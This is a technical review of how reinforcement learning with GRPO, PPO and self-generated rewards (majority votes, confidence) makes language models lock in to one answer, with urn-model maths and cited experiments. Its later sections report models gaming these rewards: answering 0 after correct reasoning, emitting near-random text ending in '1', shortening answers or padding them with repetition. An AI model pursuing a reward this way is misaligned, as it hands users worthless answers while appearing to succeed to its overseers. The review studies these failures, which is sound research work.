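Suppose all correct answers score 1 and all wrong ones score 0. Let P be the total probability of the correct answers, and let two of them have probabilities p₁ and p₂, with p₁ > p₂. Replicator dynamics would keep the ratio p₁/p₂ constant.

GRPO behaves differently because it adjusts logits. The policy gradient raises a correct answer's logit at the rate p_i(1 − P), and GRPO divides this by the standard deviation of the scores, √(P(1 − P)). Since log(p₁/p₂) is the difference between the two logits, it grows at the rate

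(p₁ − p₂) × √((1 − P)/P).

The leading answer's lead grows because the model samples it more often and every correct sample gets the same weight. Replicator dynamics would give more weight to samples of rarer answers, which would cancel the advantage of being sampled more often.

Each answer has a weight w = exp(θ), where θ is its logit, and its probability is its weight divided by the total. The logit of a correct answer rises at a rate proportional to w, so w grows at a rate proportional to w². Tied answers under GRPO therefore grow like the colours in an urn with a feedback exponent of 2, whereas under the replicator the exponent is 1, as in Pólya's urn. The correspondence is exact for the average update of a policy with one logit per answer, and approximate for a neural network.

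With an exponent of 2, the difference 1/w₂ − 1/w₁ stays constant, so the ratio can be calculated at any level of accuracy. Suppose the two correct answers start at 20% and 10%, and one wrong answer starts at 70%.

| Accuracy on the question | Ratio under the replicator | Ratio under GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (start) | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 90% | 2 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 99% | 2 to 1 | 14 to 1 |
| 99.9% | 2 to 1 | 43 to 1 |

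A group produces no update when all its answers are correct, because no score is then above average. At 99% accuracy, this happens in about 92% of groups of eight. The lead therefore widens more slowly as accuracy approaches 100%, and a run of ordinary length may end with the model still sometimes giving the second answer. Updates continue for longer on questions the model still sometimes gets wrong.

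Rad and colleagues prove the long-run version of this result. In their equations for GRPO, the correct answer with the highest initial probability ends up with all the probability, unless two are exactly tied for highest. Random scoring errors don't change the winner as long as the scorer's Youden's index is positive. The result assumes the scorer accepts all correct answers at the same rate. A test suite that times out on slow programs, for example, breaks the tie in favour of fast ones.

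### From uneven samples to a single survivor

Lochab and colleagues describe the loss of diversity as a cycle. A more probable correct answer appears more often in each group of K samples, so it contributes more in total to the update. The update widens the gap in probability, which makes the next group more uneven. Once an answer's probability falls well below 1/K, it is missing from most groups, and its probability sinks as others rise.

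The first two steps are not enough to produce a single winner. A Pólya urn also draws and reinforces its leader more often, yet it does not end with one colour taking over. The third step is the important one, and it depends on GRPO pushing logits. The paper's word "irreversible" also overstates how sharp the 1/K threshold is. With K = 8, an answer at 1% still appears in about one group in 13, and its average push is proportional to its probability both above and below 1/K. Recovery becomes slow and unlikely as the probability falls, but there is no threshold below which it is impossible.

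The paper tests the role of the starting shares with a toy policy that has 20 outputs, three of them correct. When the correct outputs started with equal shares, the winner was arbitrary. When they started in the ratio 4:2:1 or 1.5:1.2:1, the initial favourite won all five runs at each ratio. After 300 steps, the entropy among correct outputs was 16% of its maximum with the stronger skew and 32% with the milder one. In this setting, a small initial lead was therefore enough to make the outcome repeatable, though it took effect more slowly than a larger one.

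To counter the effect, Lochab and colleagues add a uniformity penalty, which is smallest when all correct answers are equally likely. In practice, they take the total push that GRPO gives to a group's correct answers and shift part of it towards the less probable ones. The setting τ, which is 0.2 for the language models, controls how much they shift. If a group has two correct answers and one is four times as probable as the other, the more probable answer gets 0.88 times its usual push and the other gets 1.12 times.

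The table shows average accuracy on five sets of competition problems. "64 attempts" counts a problem as solved if at least one of 64 samples is correct, so it rewards variety.

| Model | One attempt: GRPO | One attempt: with penalty | 64 attempts: GRPO | 64 attempts: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
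| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

The penalty also increased the variety of equations in correct solutions, from 0.182 to 0.215 on a measure of how many are unique. But some individual gains come from only a few problems. The largest, about 13 points for Qwen2.5-7B on the 2024 AIME, is four problems out of 30. Several other methods for preserving diversity also beat plain GRPO at 64 attempts, and the penalty's average was only 0.2 to 0.8 points above the best of them.

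A general entropy bonus did little in comparison. Of several bonus strengths tested on the smallest model, the best raised the 64-attempt average by 0.2 points. The bonus encourages wrong answers as much as neglected correct ones, and in the toy policy a stronger bonus moved more probability onto wrong outputs.

The penalty probably slows the concentration more than it reverses it. An even split best satisfies its stated objective, but the update only redistributes GRPO's existing push. When all the answers in a group are correct, that push is zero, so the penalty has no effect. In other groups, with τ = 0.2 and one logit per answer, the leader's log-ratio should still grow at about 80% of its former rate or slightly more. The penalty should therefore work best if applied from the start of training, before one derivation dominates.

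### Chance and the size of the steps

The calculations so far follow the average update. Sampling adds noise, and if the steps are large enough, a lucky start alone can decide the result.

The learner that Börgers and Sarin studied gives a clean example. With scores of 0 and 1, engineers call its rule linear reward-inaction: each rewarded choice multiplies the probability of every other option by 1 − α, and an unrewarded choice changes nothing. Let options A and B always score 1 and start at one half. If the learner has chosen B on each of its first k turns, the probability of A is now ½(1 − α)^k. The chance that it never chooses A is the product of the chances of choosing B every time:

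(1 − ½) × (1 − ½(1 − α)) × (1 − ½(1 − α)²) × …

At α = 0.5, the probability that A is chosen every time is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, or about 0.29. B has the same probability, so in 58% of runs the first option chosen is the only one ever chosen. At α = 0.1 the product is about 0.003, and at α = 0.01 it is about 5 × 10⁻²⁶.

Smaller steps delay lock-in but do not prevent it. With step size α, tied options lose diversity at the same rate as under genetic drift with 1/α² samples per generation. Diversity therefore halves in about 69 steps at α = 0.1 and about 6,900 at α = 0.01.

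The same noise can make a worse option win. Suppose A always scores 1, B scores 1 90% of the time, and both start out equally likely to be chosen. A standard approximation for small steps gives B about a 26% chance of taking over with a step size of α = 0.1, but about a one in 30,000 chance with α = 0.01.

Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004), in *When Can the Two-Armed Bandit Algorithm Be Trusted?*, worked out when this rule is certain to avoid the inferior option. Any constant step leaves some chance of failure, as does a step that shrinks slowly, such as one proportional to 1/√n at turn n. With a step of C/(n + C), the rule is certain to avoid the inferior option exactly when C is at most 1/q, where q is that option's chance of scoring.

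While the learner chooses only B, the probability of choosing A falls roughly as n^(−Cq). If Cq is above 1, these probabilities have a finite sum, so the learner may never try A again. If Cq is 1 or less, the sum is infinite and A keeps getting chances. Pólya's urn corresponds to C = 1, so Cq never exceeds 1.

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, extended this reasoning to policy gradients by asking how fast a policy approaches certainty if it happens to sample only one option. If the probability left for the others falls faster than 1/t after t updates, the policy can commit to an inferior option forever. This can happen with sampled natural gradients, which follow the replicator on average, because the remaining probability falls exponentially. The ordinary softmax gradient does not have this problem. For two options, a reward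 of 1 and no baseline, the remaining probability falls as about 1/(2ηt), where η is the step size, and the sum of these values is infinite.

The replicator helps rare answers much faster on average, but its sampled version can also discard them much faster by chance. The softmax gradient's guarantee may be of little practical use. At η = 5, there is a 79% chance that the other option stays unsampled while the number of updates grows tenfold.

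For tied answers under GRPO, the leader's push competes with this noise. Suppose two correct answers are nearly level, d is the gap between their logits, and A = √((1 − P)/P) is the advantage of a correct answer, treated as constant. A policy with one logit per answer takes steps of size η on groups of K samples. Each update multiplies the gap by about 1 + ηAp, where p is the probability of either answer, and adds noise with variance 2pη²A²/K. Early noise matters most because later updates amplify it. Discounted back to the start, the total noise has standard deviation √(ηA/K), so the favourite wins with probability of about

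Φ(d/√(ηA/K)),

where Φ is again the normal distribution function. With A = 1, K = 8 and one answer 10% more probable than the other, the favourite wins about 61% of runs at η = 1, 80% at η = 0.1 and 99.6% at η = 0.01. The quantity K/(ηA) plays the part of the urn's starting number of balls. Large groups and small steps make the result follow the initial favourite, while small groups and large steps leave more to chance. These numbers don't transfer directly to a language model, whose learning rate applies to weights and not to the logits of complete answers.

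### Which pretraining format wins

*Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) is one of the best tests of whether the initial favourite wins in a real language model. The team trained small models from scratch on mathematical text mixed with worked solutions in three formats. TinyGSM solutions are Python functions, OpenMathInstruct1 solutions contain code between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 solutions use ordinary language. The team then trained the models on school word problems with reinforcement learning and counted how often each format appeared. The rewards came from an answer key, not from the model's own scoring. Most runs used PPO, an older policy-gradient method from which GRPO descends.

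In every mixture, PPO made one format dominant, usually within the first pass through the problems. The winner was not reliably the most common format or the most accurate one:

| Model and solution formats | Winning format | Most common at the start? | Most accurate at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million parameters, TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM | No (28% against 62%) | Yes |
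| Same size, eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 | Yes | No |
| 1 billion parameters, all three formats | Ordinary language | No (the least common) | No |

The formats differed in accuracy, so the result for tied answers does not apply directly. If those accuracies had stayed fixed, the most accurate format should eventually have won each time. It lost in two of the three cases, which suggests that accuracy within a format changed during training. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more capacity to answer correctly in ordinary language. A common format also gets more practice, so an early lead may help create the accuracy advantage that later sustains the lead, much as Arthur's technologies improve through use.

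With the eight-copy mixture, the model seems to have locked in to an inferior format. It dropped the format that was more accurate at the start, ended with lower accuracy than the four-copy model, and deteriorated further near the end of training. This doesn't look like an accident of sampling, because training with GRPO on the same mixture led to the same dominant format and also to a collapse, from which the model did not recover. GRPO and PPO also led to the same format as each other on the four-copy mixture.

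But the final format was easier to predict than the changes along the way. When the smaller model started with all three formats, GRPO first moved it towards ordinary language and then switched it to TinyGSM. Stopping the run before the switch would have made ordinary language look like the winner. Accuracy dropped during the switch and recovered afterwards.

As the smaller model lost variety in the three-format PPO run, the majority answer among 64 samples became correct about 5 percentage points more often, but the chance that at least one of the 64 was correct fell slightly. A stronger KL penalty preserved some ordinary-language solutions and kept that chance stable, with similar single-attempt accuracy. Expert iteration, which repeatedly fine-tunes the original model on its correct solutions, shifted the mix of formats only mildly but also improved accuracy less.

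An example closer to a true tie comes from a model trained only on TinyGSM. Its solutions at first mixed two kinds of quotation mark around the text that repeats the question, then settled on one as training continued. The choice does not affect the program's result, so the reward gave no direct reason to prefer either.

Reinforcement learning can also build new strategies, as well as choose among existing ones. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) studied models that simplify symbolic expressions and found that training built shortcuts out of short chains of basic steps. Models whose pretraining gave little emphasis to these steps never reliably developed the shortcuts, while models whose pretraining emphasised them more developed the shortcuts earlier. Matching the total number of such steps in the data did not have the same effect. A strategy built this way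 may have no initial share to measure, in which case only the shares of the steps it is built from can be measured.

### What random rewards amplify

If a coin flip decides each reward, all answers tie in expected score, the scorer's Youden's index is zero, and the average push should be zero. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that accuracy could still rise. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on coin-flip rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Its accuracy rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers.

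The model's use of Python code grew along with its accuracy. Before training, 65% of its solutions contained code, although it couldn't run any. Training with random rewards eventually raised this to 95.6%. Solutions with code were correct 61% of the time and those without it 28%, so the initial favourite was also the better option. If those two rates had stayed fixed, the increase in code use would have raised accuracy by only about 10 points, so roughly half of the gain must have come from something else.

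Shao and colleagues attribute the growth to clipping, a safety limit in GRPO. The algorithm often makes several updates from one batch of samples, and it stops pushing a token (a word or piece of a word) once its probability has moved too far, usually by 20%. For a token at 10%, the upward push stops at 12% and the downward push at 8%. For a token at 90%, the downward push stops at 72%, but the upper limit would be 108%, which no probability can reach. Clipping should therefore favour tokens that are already common, even if random rewards push up and down equally often.

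They tested this by removing clipping in three ways, including making only one update per batch. None of these runs reproduced the steady rise in code and accuracy over about 650 steps. Repeated runs without clipping varied widely, with some improving and others getting worse, as expected if only chance moves tied answers. With clipping, random rewards given at four different frequencies all improved accuracy by 15 to 20 points after it initially fluctuated.

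*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) disputes this explanation and attributes the gains to test problems that the model had already seen. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. Random rewards brought no meaningful improvement on newly generated ten-step calculations. In this account, clipping still amplifies answers that are already probable, but they are probable because the model remembers them.

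*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memory explanation with a study of the layers involved. Its evidence is partly circular, though, because it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. Some of those answers may have improved for other reasons.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that clipping is not a direct source of learning. They derive a bound on the bias it introduces and conclude that it is too small to be a useful signal. They agree that clipping makes the model more certain, but find that greater certainty doesn't by itself improve accuracy. They also report gains in Llama and QwQ models, which contamination of the Qwen-Math family cannot explain. Shao and colleagues, by contrast, had found little improvement or a decline in Llama and OLMo2 models. Chen and colleagues also cite Oertell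 and others, who attribute the reported gains to details of the algorithms and tests and find that random rewards sometimes reduce performance.

The disagreement about accuracy is unresolved. Gupta and Joshi point out that the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. Shao and colleagues also say in their February 2026 revision that such gains need not reflect a real improvement in capability. There is more agreement that random rewards with clipping tend to make a model more certain of what it already favours, which is what matters for lock-in. Whether this helps depends on what the model favours. Random rewards did not clearly help Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model that used code in 92% of its solutions but was right in only 40% of those, compared with 62% of its solutions without code.

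### Repeating a run from one checkpoint

Training many copies of one checkpoint (a saved set of weights) with different random seeds is the most direct way to tell whether a derivation wins because it was the initial favourite or by chance. Suppose three correct derivations start with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, and each run ends with one of them. Any two runs will end with the same derivation if the favourite always wins, but only 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) if chance alone decides, because each derivation then wins in proportion to its starting share. An agreement rate between 38% and 100% would suggest a mixture of feedback and chance, and repeating the test with smaller steps or larger groups should move the rate towards 100% if the GRPO calculation is right.

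Existing experiments come close to this test but don't quite match it. The toy runs of Lochab and colleagues have the right design, but five wins out of five are compatible with a true chance of winning as low as 55%. Shao and colleagues repeated their runs without clipping, but measured overall accuracy and use of code rather than the answers to individual questions. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B five times in each setting, but their main results average accuracy across runs, so they don't show whether each run kept the same programs. Zhao and colleagues changed the algorithm or the KL penalty while keeping the same pretrained model, and usually got the same winning format.

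For broad habits such as a solution format, the checkpoint seems to matter more than chance. Individual derivations could be less predictable, because many start with similar small shares and a given question may appear in only a few updates. Teams that already train several seeds could check this with little extra work by saving the sampled solutions from each run and counting how often the most common derivation is the same across runs.

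## Majority vote as the score on a single question

Under a majority-vote reward, the more often a model gives an answer, the higher that answer scores on average, whether or not it is correct. On a single question, the most common answer at the start of training therefore usually wins, unless another answer is nearly as common. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could earn this reward by answering "0" to every mathematics problem.

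### Two answers and three votes

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the first with probability x. Three samples vote. The first answer wins if it appears three times, which has probability x³, or exactly twice, which has probability 3x²(1 − x). Adding the two gives the urn function

f(x) = 3x² − 2x³.

An answer with a share of 0.4 wins 35.2% of votes, and one with a share of 0.6 wins 64.8%. The drift is

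f(x) − x = x(1 − x)(2x − 1),

which is negative below one half and positive above it. The slope of f at one half is 1.5, so an even split repels, and the share moves towards 0 or 1.

This urn function is exact for an urn that adds one ball of the winning colour after each vote. A policy gradient instead compares each sample's reward with the group's average, so a unanimous group produces no update, and a 2–1 split moves the gap between the two logits by a fixed amount in the winner's favour. The first answer wins such a split with probability 3x²(1 − x) and loses it with probability 3x(1 − x)². The difference, 3x(1 − x)(2x − 1), is three times the urn's drift, so a policy with one logit per answer has the same threshold as the urn. Under this policy, the first answer's share changes more slowly near 0 and 1, as with any softmax policy gradient.

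### Youden's index now depends on the policy

With a fixed score, the sign of Youden's index J determines whether correct answers gain. A vote also has a J, but it changes as the model changes. Let x be the share of the correct answer. If the vote picks that answer, the scorer accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one, so J is 1. If the vote picks the wrong answer, J is −1. The average is

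J = f(x) − (1 − f(x)) = 2f(x) − 1,

or the chance that the vote is right minus the chance that it is wrong. With three votes, J is −0.296 at a share of 0.4 and +0.296 at 0.6. (These figures are for a new answer that did not vote. In training, the samples judge themselves, which changes J to 2x − 1 but leaves its sign the same.)

Rad and colleagues concluded that scoring errors affect the rate of learning but not its outcome. Their scorer had constant error rates, so the conclusion doesn't apply to majority voting, where the error rates change as the model trains. If the correct answer's share starts below one half, J is negative and training lowers that share, which makes J more negative.

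### More votes and more answers

Extra votes make the urn function steeper without moving its threshold. With 64 votes and random tie-breaking, an answer with a 60% share wins about 95% of the time, and the slope at one half is about 6.4. Wang and colleagues prove that with m votes, the chance that the less probable of two answers wins is at most

exp(−2m(x − ½)²).

In experiments with 16, 32 and 64 votes, using more votes made both the pseudo-labels and the improvement steadier. But if the correct answer has only a 40% share, going from three votes to 64 cuts its chance of winning the vote from 35% to about 5%.

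With more than two possible answers, the correct one needs only a plurality, meaning a larger share than any other answer. Suppose the model gives the correct answer 25% of the time and each of fifteen wrong answers 5% of the time. The correct answer then wins nearly every vote over 64 samples, although the model is wrong three times out of four. If the model instead gives the correct answer 40% of the time and one wrong answer 45% of the time, the correct answer wins only about a third of such votes.

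J can be misleading when there are many wrong answers, because it averages over all of them. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 20% of the time, a rival wrong answer 21% of the time, and each of 59 other wrong answers 1% of the time. A majority vote over 64 samples picks the correct answer about 45% of the time and the rival nearly all the rest of the time. J is about +0.3, because the vote rejects most wrong answers whichever of the two wins. But the rival still has the advantage, because it is the most probable answer. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) proves that under majority-vote training with one logit per answer, the most probable answer gains on every other answer on average.

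### Following the vote imperfectly

In the market model that Franchini reviews, where customers follow a majority of three with probability p and otherwise buy the other product, the urn function is

F(x) = p f(x) + (1 − p)(1 − f(x)) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1) f(x).

An even split is still a fixed point, but the slope there is now 1.5 × (2p − 1). The split is stable if this slope is below 1, which means that 2p − 1 is below 2/3 and p is below 5/6. Above 5/6, the shares settle at

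½ (1 ± √((6p − 5)/(2p − 1))).

That gives about 69:31 at p = 0.85 and 94:6 at p = 0.95. Counting more votes makes an even split much harder to keep. With 64 votes, the slope of f is 6.4 instead of 1.5, so an even split is stable only up to about p = 0.58.

The 5/6 threshold is exact for this urn, but it doesn't apply to a policy gradient whose pseudo-labels are sometimes reversed at random. In the urn, a customer can buy a product that nobody in the sample owns, so the losing product always gets some sales. A policy gradient can reinforce only the answers it has sampled. Reversing the label of a 2–1 group reverses its update. Reversing the label of a unanimous group gives every sample a reward of 0, so there is still no update. If each label is kept with probability p, the average update is therefore 2p − 1 times what it would be without reversals. This makes an even split unstable at any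 p above one half, so random label errors slow lock-in but don't preserve the minority answer.

### The convergence theorem

In March 2026, He and colleagues proved that, under two assumptions, majority-vote training converges to the initial majority answer. They start from the exponential update, with the KL penalty measured from the latest version of the model. In each round, the best policy for the current reward would multiply the majority answer's odds by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. A real update moves the model only part of the way toward that policy.

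The first assumption is that the same answer wins the vote in every round. The second is that every update covers at least some minimum fraction h of the distance to that round's best policy. The majority answer's probability then tends to 1, and in late rounds the probability of all other answers shrinks each time by a factor of at most

1 − h(1 − e^(−1/β)).

The theorem states a factor of e^(−1/β), but the proof supports it only for h = 1, when each update is applied in full. With β = 1, the remaining probability falls by 63% per round if h = 1, but by only 6% if h = 0.1.

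To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples in each vote. The leading answers began with shares of 6.6% to 15.1% and never lost a vote. After 50 steps, their shares were 98.5% to 99.8%, so an answer didn't need an initial majority to take over. Between steps 20 and 50, the combined probability of all other answers halved about every five to nine steps, roughly the geometric decline that the theorem predicts.

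These runs are weak evidence about votes with fewer samples, though. If two answers are split 55:45, the leader wins 99.9% of votes with 1,024 samples, about 79% with 64, and only 61% with eight. He et al. use eight samples in most of their experiments and describe the majority as reasonably stable at that size. The majority may be stable when the leader is far ahead, but in a close race the runner-up would win nearly two votes in five, and each win would narrow the gap. The theorem therefore describes the outcome once one answer has a secure lead, and doesn't show that the initial leader wins a close race.

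### What happens near a tie

Hwang and colleagues calculated the odds in a close race. Let d be the initial gap between the logits of the two leading answers and η the step size. For a policy with one logit per answer and small steps, the runner-up eventually wins with probability of about

1 − Φ(d/(c√η)),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. The constant c depends on the size of the vote and on how much probability the other answers hold. The formula has the same shape as the square-root rule for urns with power feedback, with a smaller step doing the work of a larger starting stock.

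For two answers and three votes, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, c is 2/3. Starting from 52:48 with a step size of η = 0.02, the runner-up wins about 20% of the time. This falls to about 4.5% with a quarter of that step size, and to less than 2% with the original step size and a 55:45 start. In an example from the paper with ten possible answers and eight votes, the runner-up wins 30% of runs. In 90% of 4,000 simulated runs, the last change of leader came long before the typical run locked in.

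In a neural network, a leading answer can lose even without bad luck, because answers share weights. An update that lowers a third answer can also lower whichever of the two leaders has more in common with it. In one of the paper's examples, two answers are tied and the others together hold 20% of the probability. The average update raises one leader's logit three times as much as the other's. The threshold then no longer lies at the tie, so an answer that is slightly ahead can lose.

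Hwang and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions with three language models. Before training, they measured how an update to each answer would affect the others, then simulated the competition among the answers. The simulations predicted the winning answers better than a statistical model fitted to the actual results. A simpler formula without the effects between answers matched the outcomes only with a step size 12 to 40 times too large.

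The experiments also give good evidence of lock-in. The team counted a question as decided once an answer reached 95%. In the sets of questions they kept training on for 300 steps, the winning answer kept its lead on all 1,792 decided questions. However, all the answers were single tokens, and a mathematics answer that follows pages of reasoning may behave differently.

The majority answer does change during training on such longer answers. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems while training on whole benchmarks. On the MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct either got worse at or never solved, the correct answer won about 58% of votes early in training and almost none by the final third. While the winning answer was still changing often, 41.1% of samples were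 correct, compared with 3.3% afterwards.

Many of these correct answers therefore lost from a competitive position, which the theorem's first assumption rules out. The figures don't show how often an early correct majority survives, because Lin and colleagues selected problems that had ended badly. The same model was also training on hundreds of other problems, and those updates may have caused some of the losses.

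### Evidence from one question at a time

In the largest set of single-question runs, He and colleagues trained a small model separately on each of 25 problems, for 100 passes per problem. They rewarded confidence, measured as the average log-probability of the model's own text. Training reinforced the model's initial preference on 22 problems. On the other three, the model's default answer, which it gives when it always picks the most probable next token, changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

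On the two problems that improved, the most confident sample was usually correct even though the model's default answer was wrong. Training then moved the model towards that sample. On the problem that got worse, the most confident sample alternated between right and wrong.

These runs support the theorem only indirectly. Confidence and voting both reward what the model already finds probable, so we would expect either to leave most problems unchanged, as happened with 22 of the 25. But a vote adds up all the different texts that reach the same answer, while a confidence reward can favour a single text whose answer is rare. The three exceptions therefore don't show that a vote can overturn its own majority. They also give only a rough estimate of how often changes occur, since they are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 31%.

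Voting runs on small sets of questions show more directly what happens when the majority is wrong. He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which one answer, usually a wrong one, had more than 40% of 64 samples. In a few early steps, one or two of the votes matched the correct answer. After 100 steps none did, while agreement among the samples kept rising. (The model still improved on other problems.)

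Wang and colleagues report a similar result for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained on all 30 problems of the 2025 AIME together. Almost all the pseudo-labels were wrong from the start. Agreement among the samples climbed towards 100%, and accuracy fell to zero. Because the model had solved only 0.8% of the problems before training, the run is better evidence of lock-in to wrong answers than of how much ability voting can destroy. Full training runs on larger sets give a better measure of that loss.

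### How often the first majority is wrong

If the initial leader usually wins, the share of questions with a false majority sets a rough limit on what voting can achieve. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) found in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that this share rises sharply with difficulty. Their accuracy figures for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B show how large it can be. AMC is a set of American competition problems of intermediate difficulty. The fourth column is 100% minus the third.

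| Benchmark | Single answers correct | Votes of 16 correct | False majorities | Correct after majority-vote training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 32.7% | 65.0% | 35% | 73.0% |
| AMC | 28.6% | 49.4% | 51% | 48.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 81% | 15.8% |

On every benchmark, the majority vote was right much more often than a single answer, as expected when wrong answers are scattered and the correct one needs only a plurality. On the AIME, however, the vote was wrong on about four in five questions, so voting would reward a wrong answer on those questions from the first training step.

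The last column allows a rough test of the theorem. If training locked in the initial majority answer on every question, accuracy after training would equal the accuracy of the initial vote. The two figures are almost the same on AMC and differ by about one problem in 30 on AIME. Gains on some questions could be canceling losses on others in these averages. But Wang and colleagues also tracked individual MATH-500 problems and found that a trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved about 90% of those on which its initial majority had been correct.

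On MATH-500, the trained model scored eight points higher than the initial majority vote, so it must have learned to answer some questions that the vote got wrong. A model trained on a single question has no obvious way to overcome a wrong majority, except by chance when the vote is close. When a model trains on many questions, updates from the others can help because, according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), the errors that wrong votes introduce on different questions barely align.

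## Training runs rewarded by the model's own agreement or confidence

When a model trains on a set of questions, rewarding it for agreeing with itself often raises its accuracy sharply. If the set is large and training goes on long enough, accuracy usually falls again, and in the worst cases the model gives the same answer to every question. This pattern is well established, but it is less clear that the fall is unavoidable.

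### Gains from test-time reinforcement learning

In test-time reinforcement learning, a model trains on the test questions without seeing the answers. Zuo and colleagues ran it separately on each benchmark, for 10 to 80 passes through the questions. The table shows how often a single answer was correct before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% |
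| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 32.6% → 59.3% | 55.8% → 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8% → 0% | 15.4% → 24.8% | 40.8% → 51.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B | 51.7% → 69.2% | 81.6% → 88.9% | 89.6% → 90.9% |

Gains were much smaller on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score there fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. But training this model on one benchmark also improved its scores on others, so it was not simply memorising the answers it had voted for.

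Training can also make a model's single answers more accurate than its initial vote. He and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 50.8% of questions right by a vote of 1,024 samples before training, and 68.1% with single answers afterward. (They label the benchmark AIME 2024, but the accuracies match the AMC column above.) The 1.5-billion-parameter version rose from 37.3% to 48.9% in the same comparison, but the evidence for that model is mixed because the AMC figures given earlier show no gain over its initial vote.

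### The rise and fall of Self-Rewarded Training

Shafayat and colleagues applied the same reward, in a method they call Self-Rewarded Training, to the harder task of improving a model on problems outside its training set. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 answers to each of 16 problems and trained on the majority-vote reward. They used three training sets and tested on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. The step counts for the first two training sets follow from the 16 problems per step.

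| Training set | Problems | Best accuracy compared with labelled training | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 1983–2023 | 919 | About equal | No collapse in ten passes (about 570 steps) |
| MATH | 12,000 | About equal | Collapse after more than two passes (about 1,500 steps) |
| DAPO, mostly competition problems | 17,398 | About 75% | Decline after 400 to 600 steps |

At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training, whichever dataset it trained on. On DAPO, it initially improved as fast as with an answer key.

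In the DAPO run, accuracy began to fall before the model had seen any problem twice. By step 600, it had trained on at most 9,600 of the 17,398 problems. Lock-in on individual questions requires repeated votes on the same question, so it cannot explain the decline. The harm must have spread from one question to another through the model's shared weights.

By step 1,200, the DAPO run was producing near-random text that always ended in the same answer, 1. One complete response was the word "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1. A word-based measure of diversity would therefore have risen just as the variety of answers disappeared. Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger and newer model, also collapsed on DAPO, but it stayed stable on MATH and gave mixed results on the AIME set.

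### Answering 0 to science questions

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found the same failure outside mathematics. They trained several Qwen and Llama models on sets of 1,024 problems, rewarding answers that agreed with a vote among 16 of the model's own answers. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps as it converged on a single answer.

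In one response from step 846, the model correctly worked out that preparing a sugar solution required 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. In another from the same step, it derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both responses earned the full reward because all the sampled answers agreed.

This reasoning was still sound, unlike the DAPO model's near-random text. The science model could still solve these two problems, but its final answer no longer depended on the solution. Both models would score zero on a test that grades only final answers, although the science model would probably be easier to repair.

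### Five rewards and how they fail

He et al. compared majority voting with four rewards based on confidence. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO and tuned four settings separately for each reward: sampling temperature, the number of problems per weight update, the number of answers per problem, and the strength of the KL penalty.

| Reward | What earns a high score | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
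| Majority vote | A final answer that matches the most common one | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Word probabilities far from uniform | Gradual decline |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole text | Very short answers |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per token | Repetition |
| Token-level entropy | Little uncertainty about each next token | Repetition |

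The probability reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response scores 0.35 and a 100-token response scores 0.00003. Cutting out reasoning therefore raises the score far more than improving the reasoning could.

Averaging over tokens removes this penalty on length but lets the model raise its score by adding predictable text. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5. If the model adds 300 tokens of repeated text, each with a log-probability of −0.01, the average rises to about −0.13 even though the answer is no better.

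A majority vote depends only on the final answer, so neither trick helps. Self-certainty compares the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary, which He and colleagues suggest makes it less aggressive than rewarding high probability directly. With both rewards, the model trained for a full pass through the DAPO dataset, about 270 steps, without collapsing. When they combined the most stable settings and kept training, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps.

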